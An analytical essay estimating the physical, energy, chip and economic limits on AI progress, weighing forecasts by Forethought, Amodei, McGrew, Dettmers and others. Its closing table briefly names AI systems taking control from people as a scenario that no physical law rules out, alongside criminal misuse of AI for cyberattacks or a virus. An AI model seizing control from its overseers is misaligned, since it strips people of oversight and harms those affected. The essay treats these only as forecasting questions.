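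Adding up the first three gives 23 orders of magnitude, and using all the Sun's output raises the total to 32.

The software figure comes from comparing AI training with human learning. A person's learning over a lifetime takes about 10²⁴ operations, or 10¹⁵ a second for 30 years. Forethought guessed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The brain uses 100,000 times fewer operations, so if each operation is equally useful in both, training could become at least five orders of magnitude more efficient. Forethought then adds four to ten more, because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best way to learn. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

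This is the weakest of the estimates, with a range that spans a factor of a million. No known law sets a minimum number of operations for learning something, so the figure is a judgement about how wasteful brains are. The comparison may also understate the model's efficiency, because the model learns law, medicine and a hundred languages in one training run.

The chip figure is the gap to the Landauer ceiling, of which present chip technology could close about two orders of magnitude.

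For chip production, Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could grow 100-fold. It multiplies this by a 3,000-fold increase in energy from solar power on Earth, for a total of 300,000-fold. The 3,000-fold figure looks too high. The world uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so 3,000 times as much is 6 × 10¹⁶ watts, and only about 9 × 10¹⁶ watts of sunlight reach the ground and the sea. Turning two-thirds of that sunlight into electricity would mean covering the whole planet with solar cells close to 68% efficiency, the limit for cells with an unlimited number of layers. Cells with 30% efficiency on a tenth of the surface would supply about 140 times present energy use. That lowers the estimate from five orders of magnitude to four, so growth would reach the ceiling about two and a half years sooner.

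The last nine orders of magnitude are the easiest to check. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about six billion times Forethought's figure for the Earth. A further billionfold increase is therefore physically possible, though nobody has a plan for building the collectors needed to capture that much sunlight.

### Electricity and money

If spending grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing as the year before, the computing in use grows 3.75-fold a year. Chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year, so their electricity use grows about 2.7-fold. At that rate, AI's share of the world's present electricity would rise from 0.3% to 30% in under five years. After that, AI could grow only as fast as new power stations and gains in efficiency allow.

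Money runs out at about the same time. If companies spend $500 billion a year on AI hardware, five more years of 2.5-fold annual growth would take that to $49 trillion, around two-fifths of the world's economic output. Ten years would take it to about 40 times the world's output. Anyone who extends the tenfold trend for a whole decade is assuming that the rest of the economy will grow enormously too. Genewein and colleagues extend it to a 10-billion-fold increase, but they also work out a case in which spending doesn't grow. The cost of a fixed AI task then falls fourfold a year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

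### Chips that take three months

George Hotz argues in the geohot essay that people are usually not the slow part of making hardware, since they hardly take part in the three months that a chip spends in the factory. The chip may then warp in the oven that solders it to its board, or fail after 20 minutes. Hotz also asks whether anyone has considered how barnacles would affect a data centre pictured in the ocean.

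Hotz is right that such delays exist, but a delay doesn't by itself limit output. If each batch takes three months, a factory that starts one every day also finishes one every day once the first is done. If orders grow tenfold a year, a three-month wait leaves buyers with a little over half the chips they would have had without it. The delay does more harm when each design depends on tests of the last one, because a team can then complete at most four rounds of design and testing a year. Good simulations can replace some of those rounds. Companies can also pay to shorten some delays, as in Hotz's example of using air freight instead of a three-week boat.

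Building a new chip factory is a more serious obstacle because it typically takes several years. A forecast for 2028 can therefore count the factories already under construction.

### Experiments as the bottleneck in AI research

Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who now runs the factory-automation start-up Arda, rejects the standard argument for runaway AI progress. According to Internetua's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report of an interview with him, the argument is that progress would be twice as fast if AI did half of the work of AI researchers, ten times as fast if it did 90%, and a hundred times as fast if it did 99%.

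McGrew answers that even in 2024, OpenAI's research was limited by graphics processors (GPUs) for experiments rather than by researchers. He estimates that researchers now get about 35% of the discoveries their GPUs could ideally yield. Fully automated research might raise this to 90%, a 2.6-fold gain that he compares to the step from GPT-4o to the reasoning model o3. Going from 90% to 99% would add only a tenth more. On these estimates, automation would produce one large jump and then another S-curve.

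The percentages are one person's rough guess, but the reasoning is sound if the ideal yield stays fixed. It may not, because better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a test that needs 900 GPUs today would need 100 in two years. Researchers would probably use some of the freed GPUs to run larger tests, since the benefits of some methods only appear in large models. AI could therefore speed up research by more than 2.6 times without getting near 100 times.

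### Amodei's account of what slows intelligence down

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei rejects both the view that powerful AI would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it runs out of planes, more pilots hardly help. Similarly, more intelligence helps less and less when something else is scarce.

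Amodei lists five constraints: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and physical laws. Most of them loosen with time. For instance, a better laboratory method might replace slow experiments on animals, and AI could help build the instruments that supply missing data. Amodei treats only the physical laws as absolute.

Amodei's best evidence that a shortage of intelligence often limits progress is the history of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known of it since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. He thinks that having many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent.

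Some readers found Amodei too cautious. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up or get round most of his bottlenecks. Another reply to the essay says he assumes more physical limits than will apply, and gives reversible computing as an example. Both have a point, though Amodei expects AI to find ways round most bottlenecks eventually. A forecast also needs to say how much faster progress will be and by when. Reversible computing is a poor example for this decade because ordinary chips still have so much room to improve.

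People who expect fast progress often agree about what will slow it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, told Rodriguez in an interview that his median date for human-level AI was 2029. According to the interview's summary, the main bottleneck after that will be physical embodiment and infrastructure.

### How fast factories could multiply

In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, former Epoch AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu say they dislike the phrase "intelligence explosion" and compare it to calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did many other changes. If the comparison is right, the long-run pace depends largely on how quickly machines can build more machines.

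American manufacturers had about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 and produced about $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that output had gone into new factories, manufacturers would have doubled their buildings and equipment in about two years. The need for more mines, power stations and workers would slow this down, but better management by AI might speed it up two to four times. A robot that costs $50,000 and does $100,000 of work a year would earn back its price in six months, but its makers would also need new factories. Both calculations suggest that if robots could do nearly every physical job, the stock of robots and factories could double about once a year, whereas the world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

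The pace could then increase, because industries usually cut their costs as they produce more. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. Twelve doublings, a 4,096-fold increase, take 5.6 years.

Continuing the same sum gives infinitely many doublings within six years, which is impossible. Living things suggest a more realistic top speed. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. The energy supply also sets a limit. Five percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 10¹⁴ robots using 100 watts each, or 12,000 per person.

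Before robots can do most physical jobs, AI could direct human workers. Doubling each worker's output, running firms three times as well and doubling the number of manual workers would together raise production about tenfold. That assumes the three gains don't overlap, which is optimistic.

Today's factories are far from any of this. McGrew says that a dedicated automated line takes half a year to build and becomes useless when the part changes shape, whereas a person can learn a new task in a day. Arda wants to be able to change a line in a week. An engineer at the defence company Anduril used its software to model the assembly of a component in 90 minutes instead of several days. So AI already speeds up planning for physical work, even where the machines run no faster.

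### Getting rid of the heat

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that if computing keeps growing exponentially, its main bottleneck in the coming decades will be the Earth's capacity to lose heat, rather than data or capital.

The heat from the energy people use, spread over the Earth's surface, comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre. The warming effect of the greenhouse gases that people have added is about 3 watts per square metre, so energy use would have to rise about 75-fold before its heat alone had as much effect. If AI's electricity use kept growing 2.7-fold a year, it would reach that level in about 12 years. But that would take 75 times the world's present energy supply, so AI would run short of power stations first.

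Zhu and Zhu point out that the amount of heat added depends on the energy source. Nuclear and fossil fuels release heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, while solar power mostly redirects heat that the Sun already delivers. Dark panels on bright sand do absorb some heat that the sand would have reflected.

They also suggest that AI could save more heat than it produces, for example by finding better routes for cargo ships. By their figures, tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing could save tens of thousands of tons of fuel. A ton of fuel oil holds about 11,000 kilowatt-hours, so the energy saved would be thousands of times the energy used. But they accept that cheaper transport tends to lead to more transport, which can use up the saving.

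Moving data centres into space would keep their heat away from the Earth. A one-gigawatt centre would need at least a square kilometre of radiator at 300 kelvin, even if both sides faced empty space. Physical law allows a radiator that large, but it would have to be launched.

### What a broken limit would change

The Keadby 2 power station turns 64.18% of its fuel's heat into electricity. If it could break the second law of thermodynamics and turn all of the heat into electricity, it would produce 1.56 times as much. A perfect station that obeyed the law could produce about 1.18 times as much. Building 56 more stations for every 100 would also increase output by 56%, but would use more fuel.

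| Change | Gain | Breaks a law? | Comparison with present growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas stations turn all their heat into electricity | 1.56 times the electricity | Yes | 5 months of growth in AI's electricity use |
| Chips need no outside electricity | About 1.1 times the computing per dollar | Yes | 3 months of growth in computing per dollar |
| Chips can pass the Landauer limit | None until they approach it | Yes | None before about 2070 at the present pace |
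| Researchers use GPUs as well as McGrew thinks possible | 2.6 times the results | No | 5 months of growth in effective compute |
| Ordinary chips reach their estimated ceiling | About 200 times the efficiency | No | 16 years of growth in efficiency |
| People build as many chips as Forethought thinks possible on Earth | 300,000 times the chips | No | About 14 years of growth in spending |

A real exception to the second law, as in the second row, would improve more than power stations. A machine that turned warm air into electricity could also recycle a data centre's heat, so the data centre would need no outside power once it was running. The saving would be modest at 2023 prices, when five years of electricity for a leading AI chip cost a tenth as much as the chip. A company that has chips but can't get enough power would gain far more, and the planet's heat problem would shrink too. Chip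 production would then become the main limit.

Even so, the effect on an average forecast is tiny. If we generously give such a machine a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing by 2036, its 56% gain adds 0.06% to the expected amount of electricity.

The Landauer limit matters even less for now. Today's chips are about three million times less efficient than the ceiling it implies, so removing the limit would not make them any more efficient.

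### Forecasts of growth without end

Exponential growth never reaches infinity, but some models of self-improving AI do. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, work out when this happens. Suppose capability I grows at a rate of at least

a Iᵖ,

where a is a positive constant. If p is greater than 1, capability becomes infinite no later than the time

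I₀^(1−p) / (a (p − 1)),

where I₀ is its starting value. If growth is at most this fast and p is 1 or less, it never does. With a starting value of 1, a = 0.1 per year and p = 2, the model gives infinite capability in ten years. With p = 1, capability after ten years is only 2.7 times its starting value.

When p = 2, the equation is the same as the one for a fluid whose speed becomes infinite, and the infinity again means that the equation no longer describes anything real. Jafari and colleagues show how limits on power, cooling and data movement can rule out the infinity. They recommend estimating p from measurements instead of assuming a value.

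The estimate depends heavily on how one measures capability. One proposed scale measures how far a model's errors have fallen towards an irreducible minimum. If that minimum is real, the scale has a finite maximum.

Genewein and colleagues likewise expect runaway growth to flatten into an S-curve in any finite system, but say nobody knows where the curve will bend. This uncertainty matters much more than the curve's rise to infinity. A model may correctly predict that progress will speed up until 2030 even if its forecast for 2040 is wrong.

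### Treating today's efficiency as a law

The opposite mistake is to treat a limit on present machines as permanent. Epoch AI avoided this in *Predicting GPU Performance*, an early study of 1,948 GPUs. The study predicted that progress would stop between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second, because transistors can't keep shrinking. But its figures were for 32-bit numbers and assumed no change in the basic technology. NVIDIA's Rubin performs 1.75 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, but on 8-bit numbers, so it doesn't contradict the prediction.

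*Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from similar facts. Tim Dettmers, an expert on running AI models with numbers stored in few bits, starts from the premise that computing is physical. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but a chip still has to move data to the circuits that use it. For example, a processor's larger memory caches use the same technology as its smaller ones but are slower because they are further away.

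Dettmers argues that GPUs stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, he says, designers have relied on tricks that work only once, such as special circuits for matrices, faster memory, and 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He expects rack-level improvements to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also argues that steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources. Better GPUs used to supply those resources, and without them he expects AI scaling to last "maybe one, maybe two more years". He thinks a superintelligence would face the same diminishing returns, so it could fill gaps in ability but not set off runaway progress.

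Much of this is right. Moving data does use far more energy than arithmetic, and nobody can shorten a number below one bit. But there may be more tricks even if each one is finite, and the essay says present designs are close to an optimum without deriving it. Ho and colleagues put the ceiling for ordinary chips about 200 times above the leading chip of 2023, and they leave out several promising technologies. Building more can also keep resources growing exponentially, at least for some years. If each step of progress takes ten times the effective compute of the last, Forethought's 23 orders of magnitude still allow 23 steps.

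Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes a reply by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on making chips run AI efficiently. Fu argues that large training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and that running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Using the full speed for training would give a fivefold gain, though no real program manages that. Developers had also trained the models of late 2025 on older chips. Dettmers's deadline for scaling runs until December 2027, so it is too early to call his forecast wrong, but AI's mathematical results of autumn 2026 show that progress hadn't stalled within the first year.

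Stiefel and Coggan's *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that a superintelligence would need orders of magnitude more energy than an industrial society has. Its reasons are that computers use far more energy than brains and that a superintelligence would have to outdo a large population rather than one person.

Whether the power supply limits AI depends on how many human brains the machine has to match. A brain runs on about 20 watts. If it performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the best chips of 2026 need about 100 watts to do the same at peak speed, and about 500 watts at 20% of peak. At 500 watts each, matching all eight billion human brains would take about 4 × 10¹² watts, more than the world's electricity supply. Matching a million brains would take 500 megawatts, which one very large data centre could use. If the brain performs a hundred times as many operations,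 matching a million would take 50 gigawatts, nearly as much electricity as Germany uses.

So the argument applies to a machine that runs on today's chips and copies the thinking of everyone alive. A million tireless experts working together would meet most definitions of superintelligence without repeating what billions of people think in parallel. Stiefel and Coggan limit their conclusion to "current computer architectures" and suggest imitating biology to get past the limit. Their "hard limit" is therefore an engineering limit that better technology can raise.

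### Which claims need a broken limit

Genewein and colleagues warn that a superintelligence would not be all-powerful, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or restore the climate. The reasons for doubt differ for each claim.

| Claim about AI | Does it need a broken limit? | What mainly decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A $1 billion AI task will cost $1,000 in ten years | No | Continued progress in chips and algorithms |
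| Biologists will make major discoveries ten times as often | No | Talent, experiments and clinical trials |
| The economy will double every year | No | Robots that can do nearly all physical work |
| Criminals will use AI for cyberattacks or to make a dangerous virus | No | Access, skill and defences |
| AI systems will take control from people | No | The systems' aims and abilities, and human oversight |
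| Collectors around the Sun will power AI | No | Factories and materials in space |
| AI will predict a chaotic system far into the future | In effect, yes | How fast small errors grow |
| AI will build engines that run on warm air alone | Yes | The second law of thermodynamics |
| AI will send messages faster than light | Yes | Relativity |
| AI's intelligence will become infinite on some date | Yes | Finite energy, memory and speed |

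The best-known dangers are all in the upper part of the table. An AI that helps someone make a virus uses ordinary chemistry, so proving that no AI can beat the Carnot limit doesn't make that less likely. The same is true of the medical advances people hope for.

Chaos is a less obvious case. Amodei gives the prediction of chaotic systems as an example of something even a very powerful AI could improve only slightly. In these systems, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend a useful forecast by only 20 days, and a millionfold improvement extends it by 40.
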